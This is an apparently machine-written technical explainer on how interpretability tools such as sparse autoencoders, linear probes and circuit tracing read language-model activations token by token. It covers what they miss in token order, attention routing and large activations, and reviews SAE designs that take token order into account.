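# What interpretability methods miss in token order, attention patterns and rare large activations

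## How interpretability tools read a model one token at a time

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from the numbers inside it. In large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, these numbers are grouped into vectors, one for each position in the text at each stage of the computation. Most interpretability tools turn a single vector into something a person can read, such as a list of concepts, a yes-or-no answer or, more recently, a paragraph of English. AI companies have begun to use these tools to check models before release, hoping to catch things a model does not write out.

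A language model does much of its work by moving information between tokens. Anything that depends on word order, distance or several words at once may be missing from any single token's vector, or may be there in a form the tool handles badly. How much a tool misses depends on how the model moves information and on what the tool takes as input.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Every token position has its own residual stream, so a prompt of 500 tokens in a 32-layer model yields 16,000 residual vectors,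 one per position after each layer.

A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part, usually called an MLP, works on one position at a time and has no access to the neighbours. Attention is what carries information from one position to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head adds to the vector at position $p$ the quantity

$$W_O \sum_{j \le p} A_{pj}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$. The matrix $W_V$ picks out what to copy from there and $W_O$ sets how to write it into the new place. The numbers $A_{pj}$ are the attention pattern: weights that add up to one and fix how much position $p$ takes from each earlier position. They come from a separate calculation, in which position $p$ produces a vector called a query, every position up to $p$ produces a key, and a good match between query and key gives a large weight. Elhage and colleagues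 stress that the two jobs come apart cleanly. The query-key (QK) circuit decides where a head looks, and the output-value (OV) circuit decides what it copies.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the phrase "A scared, winged creature". At "creature", a head might produce a query that matches the keys of adjectives. It would then copy some information about "scared" and "winged" into the vector for "creature", and the MLP would combine the pieces. However, a head at layer 10 can read only what earlier positions contain by layer 10. If the model first computes something at the position for "winged" in layer 15, the layer-10 head cannot retrieve it, and the model may have to compute it again.

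Many current models encode word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that grow with position, so how well a query matches a key depends partly on how far apart their tokens are. In these models, order affects where attention goes before it affects the residual vectors.

Which token a head attends to can also carry information. *InversionView* (2024) examined a head that, on an arithmetic task, attended to only one of two tens digits. The head's output still encoded the rough size of the other digit, somewhere from 4 to 8. This information came through the queries and keys, without the digit being copied across.

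### What the tools take in and give out

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A direction together with its strength is a feature, and with luck a feature matches a concept that someone can name. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, write the training objective in a general form. The SAE learns a dictionary $D$ and strengths $z_p$ that make this small:

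$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\Big(\|x_p - D z_p\|^2 + \lambda R(z_p)\Big), \qquad z_p = f(x_p)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the features fail to reproduce. The second penalizes using many features at once. One vector goes in, and a short list of features with their strengths comes out. The sum never combines position $p$ with any other position. As *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out, the usual average also gives every position equal weight, so a comma counts as much as a name.

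A linear probe is simpler. A researcher collects vectors from labelled texts, say honest and dishonest statements, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x_p + b)$$

comes out near one for one label and near zero for the other. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from zero to one. Again one vector goes in, and this time a single probability comes out. Somebody has to choose which position to use. The common choices are the last token, or an average or maximum over many tokens, which researchers call pooling.

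Attribution methods ask how one part of the computation influences another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, take a whole prompt and draw a graph whose nodes are features, each at its own position and layer. Their features come from a relative of the SAE that imitates what the MLPs do. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

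Here $a_s$ is how strongly the source is active, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of all the linear routes from source to target, with the attention pattern frozen at its values on that prompt. The graph links positions, unlike an SAE or a probe, but each node is still the strength of a single direction at a single position, with around a hundred active per token.

The newest of these tools also takes a single vector as input, but its output is a written description, which is far more expressive than a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a vector in English and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release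 audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

These tools all simplify by measuring only how strongly each direction is active, either at one position or on average. Suppose we run a model on a 500-token prompt, then shuffle the vectors it produced at one layer. An SAE returns the same features in shuffled order, with the same average error, and a probe that averages over tokens returns exactly the same answer. Lubana and colleagues prove a formal version of this for SAEs, whose objective treats tokens as independent.

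Methods other than SAEs and probes also read a model one token at a time. *The Other Mind* (2025) looked for neurons that respond more to years as dates than as plain numbers. It compared activations in the two conditions, focusing on the last token. A neuron qualified if the mean difference was more than two standard deviations and the difference had the same sign for over 95 percent of years. This is a sensible way to find neurons that are simply more active in one condition, but it would miss a neuron whose signal lay in how its activity rose and fell along the sentence, unless that pattern also showed at the end.

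### The comparison with spikes

Neuroscientists have debated a similar question for decades. Nerve cells communicate in spikes, which are brief, nearly identical pulses. Under a rate code, the number of spikes in a period of time carries the message, while under a temporal code their exact timing also carries part of it. If one cell fires six times in a tenth of a second in a quick burst, and another fires six times in the same period at even intervals, both send the same message under a rate code.

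*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) defines the firing rate as the spike count in a window divided by the window's length, and describes the activation of an artificial unit as a "rate-like abstraction". Similarly, a feature has a strength but no timing, so interpretability tools may be measuring rates in a system that also uses time.

The parallel fails if taken literally, because transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, have no spikes, and the clock time at which a value appears doesn't affect the computation. "Time" in a language model can only mean token order or depth. *Transformer dynamics: a neuro inspired approach to mechinterp* uses depth, treating the 64 updates that a token's vector receives in the 32-layer model Llama 3.1 8B as 64 steps of pseudo-time. This section considers token order.

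A transformer also represents order differently from a code based on spike timing. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) compares a transformer's position signals to timestamps written on envelopes, whereas in a temporal code the order in which the envelopes arrive is itself the message. This gives interpretability researchers an advantage over neuroscientists, because a tool can in principle recover position from a vector if the transformer has written it there, while timing cannot be recovered from a spike count.

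The comparison does hold for pooling, because averaging a feature over a document discards token order just as counting spikes in a window discards their timing. A tool that keeps a separate reading for every position has not yet discarded anything. The information is lost when someone looks at those readings one by one.

### Why one vector holds so much

Reading one vector at a time works as well as it does because attention has already added context from other tokens to each vector. The approach would fail if each vector held information only about its own token.

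Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, show this happening step by step. They trained a small five-layer transformer on artificial sentences of 32 symbols. A tree generates each sentence. The symbol at its root expands into a pair, each symbol in that pair expands into another pair, and so on for five levels. Because they knew the tree behind each sentence, they could use regression to check which of its nodes each vector encodes. Before the first layer, a vector encodes only its own symbol. After one layer, the vector at position 2 encodes the parent of symbols 1 and 2. After two, the vector at position 4 encodes the grandparent of the first four symbols. From the third layer on, the pattern is less tidy.

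Real text has no known tree, but it shows related patterns. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, Cagnetta and Acevedo find that vectors at distant positions resemble each other more in deep layers than in shallow ones. They trace this to features that stay active over long stretches. A tool that reads one vector at a time has many chances to detect a topic that persists like this. Lubana and colleagues find that up to 80 percent of the variance in a vector lies within the space spanned by the 500 vectors before it. Any 500 vectors would account for some of the variance, so they also plot a baseline.

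Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Their tool took the vector at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and produced a description that repeatedly mentioned rabbits. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit". Because such descriptions often get details wrong, the researchers tested this one. They edited it to be about a mouse, turned the edited description back into a vector and added that to the model's own. The rhyme changed in about half the attempts.

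Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove an even stronger result about single vectors in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never give the same vector at the last token. They also compared 100,000 prompts, some five billion pairs, and found no match in any model. They therefore argue that missing information is never the reason a probe fails.

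A vector can be unique to its prompt without letting someone checking the model read the prompt's properties from it. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for the closest pair of prompts were 0.001 apart. That is well above the threshold for a match, but an SAE's reconstruction error could easily be larger. The paper's method for recovering a prompt uses the vectors at every position. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the vector there. It recovered every token in a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. According to the paper, doing this efficiently from the last vector alone is still an open problem.

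The guarantee also covers only text the model has already processed. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that a vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position. A vector from the middle of a prompt therefore does not depend on the text in the second half.

### What the vectors of one layer determine

If the vector at the last position identifies the prompt, then it mathematically determines everything the model computes, since anyone with the prompt and the weights could run the model again. But the network's next layer can't rerun the model. It applies fixed matrices to the vectors it receives, and it needs the vectors at all positions.

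Within one pass through the model, all the residual vectors at a layer $\ell$ together determine everything computed later, including the attention patterns. The queries, keys and values of the next attention step are fixed functions of those vectors and their position numbers. The queries and keys give the attention pattern, and the pattern and values give what each head adds. The MLP then works on each position separately, which produces the vectors at layer $\ell+1$. The same steps repeat up to the final layer, where the last position's vector gives the probabilities for the next token.

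Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, state this as a proposition and test it. They ran a small model on "What is the capital of Australia?" and on "What language is spoken in France?", then replaced the second run's residual vectors with those from the first and let the model finish. It answered "Canberra", with exactly the same output probabilities as in the Australia run, whichever of its 30 layers they made the swap at. The same held at all 24 layers of a second model. The architecture guarantees this result, so the experiment mostly confirms that the software has no hidden side channel. The position numbers also matter. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers count positions from the start of a moving window, and keys recomputed with ordinary position numbers were wrong.

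No single vector at layer $\ell$ determines the model's answer. At the next layer, attention adds information from other positions to the last one, so a change at any of them can alter the answer even if the last vector at layer $\ell$ stays the same. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), for example, replacing the first token's vectors with sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions made the model's predictions markedly worse in layers where those vectors are unusually large, even though these reconstructions were the most accurate of any position relative to the vectors' size. The predictions probably got worse because the first token's vector matters for predictions at other tokens and hardly at all for its own.

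The full set of vectors at one layer is enough to determine the model's prediction for only the next token. Suppose an auditor records layer 20 of a 32-layer model as it generates text. Each new token starts at the bottom of the stack. At layer 3, the model compares the new token's query with the keys of earlier positions, which it computed from their layer-3 vectors and stored. The auditor's record does not include these keys. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines the model's working state as the keys and values of every layer for all tokens so far. It proves that this store, together with the final vector at the last token, is what links the text so far to the text that follows.

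Information that an early layer adds to the residual stream usually reaches later layers, because it stays there until another layer removes it. But layers can remove information, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this. A later token could then pick up information from an earlier position at layer 3, even if that information is gone from the earlier position by layer 20. The later token's own layer-20 vector may show the effect, so a tool that keeps running while the model writes has another chance to detect it.

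### Four ways to miss information

A tool that works on vectors one at a time can miss information in four ways.

1. Splitting: the information is in the vector, but the tool breaks it into pieces that no longer look related. When a dialogue runs through the days of a week, the vectors can lie along a smooth curve, and by the argument of Lubana and colleagues an SAE with too few active features may give neighbouring points on it quite separate features.
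2. Spreading: several positions hold the information between them, and no one vector has it all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this as one reason why changing the couplet's planned rhyme at the line break worked only half the time: the plan may be "diffuse across tokens".
3. Routing: the information lies in where attention looks. When a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on attention patterns, which their method leaves unexplained.
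4. Dropping and swamping: the information sits in tokens that the tool discards, or very large values at a few tokens drown out the rest. The first token and punctuation marks carry the largest spikes, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an argument that the model stores a summary of the preceding text there, which anyone who filters out those tokens as outliers would lose.

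A better dictionary could fix splitting without changing the tool's input, and weighting the same vectors differently might fix swamping. But no dictionary can recover a plan spread over six tokens from one of them, or explain an attention pattern from the vector at one end of it. For those, the tool needs to read several positions at once, or the queries and keys themselves.

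## The assumption in sparse autoencoders that tokens are independent

An SAE can split one piece of information into features that seem unrelated. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which amounts to assuming that the features active at one token are independent of those active at the next. They support this with a short derivation about the objective and measurements of real activations.

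### From the training loss to a prior

The derivation rereads the SAE's loss as a problem in probability. Suppose each residual vector came about in two steps. A random draw from some distribution, called the prior, fixes the feature strengths $z_p$. Adding up the matching directions, plus a little noise, then gives the vector $x_p$. Someone who sees only the vectors can ask which strengths most probably produced them. By Bayes' rule, that means minimizing

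$$-\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid z_1,\dots,z_T)\; -\; \log P(z_1,\dots,z_T)$$

If the noise is Gaussian and independent at each position, the first term is, up to constants, the sum of the squared errors $\|x_p - Dz_p\|^2$. This is the SAE's reconstruction error. The second term must then be the sparsity penalty, which is also a sum over tokens. Undoing the logarithm turns that sum into a product:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{p=1}^{T} R(z_p)\Big) \;=\; \prod_{p=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_p)}$$

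Tokens are independent when their joint probability splits into one factor per token. Here every factor is also the same function, so all tokens share one distribution. Apart from the encoder's limits on which feature strengths are possible, training an SAE is a search for the most probable explanation, assuming that each token's features are drawn independently of earlier tokens.

A feature for French text might be active at 40 tokens in a row or at 40 tokens scattered across unrelated English documents. If the activation strengths are the same, the sparsity penalty is the same, and the prior makes the two cases equally likely. In real text, the first case is far more common.

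The number of active features depends only on $z_p$, so under the prior it also has the same distribution at every token position. For example, the expected number is the same at token 5 as at token 500. Some types of trained SAE have to follow this more strictly than others.

| Type of SAE | What keeps the features few | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | a penalty on their total strength | free to vary |
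| JumpReLU | a penalty on each active feature | free to vary |
| TopK | a hard limit at every token | exactly $K$ |
| BatchTopK | a limit on the average over a batch | varies around an average of $K$ |

Only TopK autoencoders force every token to use the same number of features. The other types can use more late in a text if that lowers the error enough to justify the extra features.

### Points on a circle

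The second result of Lubana and colleagues concerns the budget $K$. Suppose the vectors near some point lie on a smooth surface with $m$ dimensions, where a curve has one dimension and a sheet has two. If $K$ is smaller than $m$ and the reconstruction error is low, the SAE must describe some neighbouring points with different sets of features, which Lubana and colleagues call support switching. If all the points in the neighbourhood used the same $K$ features, their reconstructions would be sums of $K$ fixed directions and would fill at most $K$ dimensions. The data fill $m$ dimensions, so the reconstructions could not stay close to them.

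Language models seem to arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in a loop. Suppose a sparse autoencoder represents points on a circle of radius one using eight features that point outwards at intervals of 45 degrees, with only one active at a time. The best code for a point uses the feature with the nearest direction, at a strength equal to the cosine of the angle between them. A point at 22 degrees gets the 0-degree feature with strength 0.93, while a point at 23 degrees gets the 45-degree feature with the same strength. These points are only one degree apart, but their codes share no active feature. A point at 67 degrees also gets the 45-degree feature with strength 0.93, so it has the same code as the point at 23 degrees, even though they are 44 degrees apart.

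Adding features reduces the error but makes the jumps more frequent. The squared error, averaged around the circle, is 18 percent of the vector's squared length with four features, 5 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with 24. The SAE with 24 features is excellent by the usual measure, even though it cuts the circle into 24 pieces.

In this example the budget and the dimension are both one. Lubana and colleagues include equal values in their proposition, but their proof covers only budgets smaller than the dimension, and the proposition can fail when the two are equal. For example, if the vectors lie along a straight ray from the origin, one feature reproduces them all without any switching. The circle requires switching because it curves, so whether features switch depends on the shape of the data as well as the budget.

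Trained SAEs behave much like the example. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle, and the features divided it into arcs. The loss kept falling slowly as they added dozens of features. They worry that a large SAE might use up its dictionary on a few common curves and never represent rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct concepts. However, when they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the SAEs no longer divided up the shape and the loss levelled off early. They leave open which case is closer to a real language model.

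*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines SAEs trained on artificial data with known curved shapes and SAEs trained on language models. On the artificial data, when the limit on active features was too low, the SAE split each shape across unrelated features. With about the right limit, a small fixed group of features covered each shape, and when the limit was too high, many redundant features became active at once. The SAEs trained on language models showed a mixture of features that covered a shape together and features that each covered a local piece. The limit may usually be too low in practice, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) conclude in *Sparse but Wrong* that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features, which makes them merge concepts that tend to occur together.

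So far, the argument does not depend on word order, because the proposition holds for any smooth set of vectors, including one collected from unrelated sentences. It becomes a claim about text only if activations outgrow the budget as the text continues.

### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues looked for such growth in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, running both on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They first estimated how many dimensions the vectors at a given position occupy. They took the vectors at position $t$ from many texts, scaled each to length one and computed

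$$d_t = \frac{1}{\text{average of } (x_i \cdot x_j)^2 \text{ over pairs of different texts}}$$

The estimate is about $k$ if the vectors spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in both models. It stayed nearly flat in the control, a "stationary surrogate" made by shuffling the positions within each text.

The estimate measures how much vectors vary from text to text, while the budget limits how many features one vector can use. The rise in the estimate therefore doesn't quite show that the number of concepts needed to explain a vector grows, which is how they interpret it. If every text's vector at position 500 pointed along one of 1,000 perpendicular directions, chosen at random, the estimate would be about 1,000, even though each vector would need only one feature.

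Reconstruction error is more direct evidence. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that tokens at later positions are harder to reconstruct and suggests that their vectors hold more features. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large public set of SAEs, reports that the error in Gemma 2 9B rises quickly from near zero over the first few tokens, then more slowly, and then levels off. This is consistent with the budget becoming a constraint early in a text, but gives little reason to think the problem keeps getting worse over thousands of tokens.

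Correlations between tokens also change along the text. Lubana and colleagues compared each vector with those 5 to 20 tokens before it and found that the similarity at a given distance depended on the pair's position in the text. The surrogate for this test replaces the similarity at each distance with its average over all positions, so it is flat by construction and serves mainly as a visual baseline.

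The paper's figure of up to 80 percent of variance explained by the 500 preceding vectors doesn't involve the surrogate. The paper plots a baseline for this figure without defining it, and the choice of baseline matters. A residual vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, so even 500 random directions would capture about 22 percent of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction. Vectors from an unrelated text would probably capture more, because activations tend to favour certain directions whatever the text. Some of the 80 percent therefore reflects the general shape of the model's activations, but we can't tell how much from the figure alone.

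### Persistence in individual features

A better control is text whose sentences are intact but don't form a coherent whole. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, made such text by joining sentences from the Pile so that no two adjacent sentences came from the same document. They compared it with ordinary documents, using two standard kinds of SAE whose training ignores token order. The SAEs had 16,384 features, with about 20 active per token, and the models were Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

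Their measure starts from a feature's direction $d_j$ and asks how far each residual vector points along it, $s_j(p) = d_j \cdot x_p$. When the feature is active at position $p$, this value is above its average. The persistence at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is the share of that excess which remains $\tau$ tokens later:

$$\rho_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,s_j(p+\tau) \mid j \text{ active at } p\,] - \mathbb{E}[s_j]}{\mathbb{E}[\,s_j(p) \mid j \text{ active at } p\,] - \mathbb{E}[s_j]}$$

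A value of one means all of the excess remains, and zero means the vectors have returned to their average.

In natural text, the median persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag Luo and colleagues tried. In shuffled text, it reached roughly zero much earlier. The power laws they fitted to the two declines had exponents of about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled text. On those curves, natural text would keep around 26 percent of its one-token persistence after 64 tokens, and shuffled text 2 or 3 percent. Since both kinds of text contain whole sentences, the difference must come from something that runs through the whole document, such as its topic or style.

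The measure uses the residual vectors, not the SAE's output. A high value could mean that the feature is active again later, or that later vectors still point weakly in its direction without activating it in the SAE. A second experiment is relevant here because it covers only what the SAE failed to reproduce.

Luo and colleagues added a correction to the SAE's reconstruction of a token, based on the features active $\tau$ tokens earlier. Each earlier feature could contribute only along its own direction, scaled by a weight. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and tested them on 100 others. If the SAE had already extracted everything that persists across tokens, the correction would not improve the reconstruction.

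Using features from earlier tokens to correct the SAE's output reduced its error very slightly. On Pythia, the previous token's features removed 0.89 percent of the remaining error for one kind of SAE and 0.61 percent for the other. At a lag of 32 tokens, the reductions were 0.22 and 0.13 percent. On Gemma, the reduction was about 0.40 percent at a lag of one token and 0.02 percent at 16. When the earlier features came from shuffled text, the correction made the error slightly worse. Between 76 and 91 percent of the fitted weights for the previous token were positive, so for most features, being active at one token predicts that the SAE will understate the same direction at the next.

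These percentages are shares of the error, which is a small part of the vector. For Pythia, the largest gain is about 0.06 percent of the total variance. A correction that combined many earlier tokens would presumably recover more, but ordinary SAEs appear to capture nearly everything that a simple carry-over from one earlier token could supply.

### How closely features follow the current token

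In small models, a large share of SAE features describe the current word, which may be surprising if context persists in the vectors and SAEs reproduce the vectors fairly well. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features serve to reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70 percent serve to reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, 76 percent of the features became active when the model read just one token after its start-of-text marker, with no other context. Some of the remaining features responded to none of the 212,000 most common short sequences, and these tended to have more interesting meanings.

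Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to two causes. First, even in deep layers, a vector resembles the one its token would produce alone. They found this by comparing the two for 38,000 prompts. Second, some short sequences appear more than a million times as often as others in the training text, and an SAE trained to minimize average error does best by learning the common ones first.

They then gave the SAE a lookup table with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

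$$\hat{x}_p = D z_p + b + W_{\text{lookup}}(\text{token}_p)$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. The table supplies whatever follows from the token's identity, and the features only have to describe the rest. On GPT-2 small this gave the same reconstruction quality with about 25 percent fewer active features, and fewer than 5 percent of the features now responded strongly to any single token. The larger Pythia 1.4B also benefited: at layer 12, replacing the model's vectors with reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 4.5 percent with the table and by 7.6 percent without it, although training was short.

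The lookup table makes features depend less on single tokens, even though the new SAE treats tokens as independently as the old one did. Its loss is a sum over positions, and it has no access to neighbouring positions. So the independence assumption can't be the whole reason features follow the current token so closely.

The sparsity penalty is another possible explanation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider a vector with two parts: a cue that always points the same way, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning, and richer content spread over many directions. They prove that the penalty suppresses the richer content exponentially as the number of directions grows. For example, the cue might have a strength of 1 in one direction, while the richer content has the same total energy spread over 100 directions,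 giving each a typical strength of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and perpendicular directions, the penalty shrinks every strength by 0.2 and sets any below 0.2 to zero. The cue's strength falls to 0.8, so it keeps 64 percent of its energy, while the richer content keeps about 1 percent.

Their experiments fit this. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into ordinary text was enough to activate 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

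The figures for GPT-2 depend on what counts as a token feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies a stricter standard and finds that only 0.8 to 1.48 percent of features in GPT-2 small are single-token features, with the higher share in wider dictionaries. The share also falls to roughly a third of its value with every tenfold increase in model size. The two results are compatible if most features that respond to a common token when it appears by itself also respond to other tokens or to context, which would make them sensitive to the current token but not specific to it.

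### Lost information or an awkward form

An SAE's prior that tokens are independent doesn't prevent the same feature from being active at many tokens in a row, just as someone who believes coin tosses are independent can still record 40 heads in a row. A French feature can be active at 40 consecutive tokens if each token's vector points clearly enough in that feature's direction. This often happens because the vectors already contain context.

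The independence assumption prevents an SAE from using one token as evidence about another, because the best code for position $p$ depends on $x_p$ alone. The SAE is therefore most likely to miss weak signals that last for many tokens. Suppose the French feature has been active for 20 tokens and the next vector points only weakly in its direction. A reader who knew the previous 20 would conclude that the text is still in French. But the SAE applies the same threshold as it would in the middle of an English document, so the feature may not activate.

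SAEs that take token order into account reconstruct vectors about as well as ordinary SAEs, which suggests that treating tokens as independent doesn't destroy much information. Lubana and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with their own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, which predicts part of each vector from earlier ones. The best ordinary SAE had normalized errors of 0.152 on stories, 0.139 on web text and 0.149 on code, compared with 0.139, 0.139 and 0.152 for Temporal Feature Analysis. Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE, which carries features over from one token to the next, explains 73 percent of the variance on Gemma, the same as the best ordinary SAE. Equal reconstruction is less surprising given that time-aware SAEs can still be trained to reproduce each token's vector. *Beyond Token Scale* makes this point about a design that also ties neighbouring tokens' features together.

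Ordinary SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis differ more in their codes than in their errors. Lubana and colleagues split the activations for a story into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part of about equal energy. For each part, they measured how closely the similarities between tokens matched the similarities between their codes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. The predicted part of the Temporal Feature Analysis code scored 0.75 for the slow part.

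The comparison uses lists of features, so it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs had discarded the slow part. On the circle, two neighbouring points had lists with nothing in common, even though the code still contained roughly where each point was. Bhalla and colleagues make the general point that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, and that the open question is whether it does so in a form that anyone can use.

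In a test by Luo and colleagues, an ordinary SAE's output contained information about a text's subject that was spread over neighbouring tokens. They joined passages from exam questions in five subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the current subject from the SAE's features at one token. With all the features available, the probe reached an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then kept the same encoder but replaced each feature's strength with a running average in which older values fade by a tenth per token, and the AUC rose to 0.91. A much slower fade, of a hundredth per token, gave only 0.87, probably because it mixed the current subject with the previous one.

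Averaging brings out the topic by blurring the details of each token, so the averaged features reproduced individual vectors poorly. The share of variance explained fell from 73 percent to 25 percent, or to 33 percent after Luo and colleagues refitted the decoder.

With 20 active features per token, the ordinary SAEs in this study had a reconstruction error of about 6 percent of the variance on Pythia and 27 percent on Gemma. No analysis of a token's feature list can recover that lost information. The correction from one earlier token recovered less than 1 percent of the error, so the independence assumption probably accounts for little of it. The assumption's main drawback is that persistent information ends up in scattered features and weak signals, where someone reading one token at a time is likely to overlook it.

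## Sparse autoencoders that take token order into account

An ordinary SAE tends to represent information that lasts for many tokens as scattered features and weak signals. Since 2025, researchers have built several SAEs to gather this information into a form that people can follow through a text. Four designs cover the main approaches, and they differ most in how much of the text they use to encode a token.

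| Design | What it uses to encode a token | What it assumes about text |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | that token's vector | meaning changes little from one token to the next |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | that token's vector and all earlier ones | context supplies part of each vector, and the rest is new |
| Persistent SAE | that token's vector and a fading record of earlier features | each feature fades at its own fixed rate |
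| Temporal crosscoder | the vectors at several positions | one feature can describe several tokens together |

A Temporal SAE uses neighbouring tokens only in training. Afterwards it takes in one vector at a time, as an ordinary SAE does, so it can only give a better description of what that vector contains. The other three designs still take in other tokens after training, so in principle they could detect information that no single vector holds.

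### Training neighbouring tokens to share features

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from how people produce language. Someone explaining photosynthesis keeps the same subject and purpose for many words, while a plural ending or a capital letter concerns only one word. They assume that a model's vectors contain both kinds of information. They also assume that subject and purpose alone are enough to roughly reconstruct the vector, and that these are nearly the same at any two tokens of a text. The last assumption is too strong for a long document that changes topic, but the method's standard training applies it only to adjacent tokens.

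A Temporal SAE sets aside 20 percent of its dictionary for lasting properties, the "high-level" features, and leaves 80 percent for details. Let $u_p$ be the strengths of the high-level features at position $p$, and $D_{\text{high}}$ their directions. Leaving out constant vectors, the loss at one token is

$$\|x_p - D_{\text{high}}\,u_p\|^2 + \|x_p - D z_p\|^2 + \alpha\, L_{\text{neighbour}}$$

The first term pushes the high-level features to reconstruct the vector without the low-level ones. The second covers the whole dictionary, so the low-level features learn what the high-level ones miss. An earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, had the same two terms, which makes it a natural baseline. In the versions that *Beyond Token Scale* and Luo and colleagues trained, the second term has four times the weight of the first.

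The neighbour term is the new part. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from many texts. If $s_{ik}$ is the cosine similarity between the high-level features of the later token in pair $i$ and those of the earlier token in pair $k$, half of the term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

and the other half swaps the roles of earlier and later tokens. The loss falls when a token's features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of tokens in other pairs. Without the other pairs, an SAE could make neighbours match perfectly by activating the same features everywhere. With 1,000 pairs, that would give a loss of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, for each half. If neighbours matched perfectly and tokens from different pairs had no features in common, the loss would be about 5.9.

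Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, then checked what the features contained using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They used a probe on between 1 and 20 features at one token to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, or the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE did clearly better than ordinary SAEs on the subject and the question, and about as well on the part of speech. It explained 75 percent of the variance on Gemma, compared with 75 and 76 percent for the two baselines.

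The results depend a lot on the neighbour term. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with a plain penalty on the difference between adjacent tokens, the probe's accuracy on Pythia fell by 7 points for the subject and 10 for the question. When they paired each token with a random one from the 25 or so before it, instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy rose by 11 points for the question but fell by 10 for the part of speech and 2 for the subject. So the distance between paired tokens partly determines what the SAE learns, and users have to choose that distance before they know what there is to find.

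They also joined unrelated passages and plotted the most active features across the combined text. Features switched on and off near the joins, except for a few that stayed active in a later passage on a different subject. This could easily be mistaken for noise, but a Temporal SAE encodes each token from its own vector, so the later vectors must still have contained the signal for the old subject.

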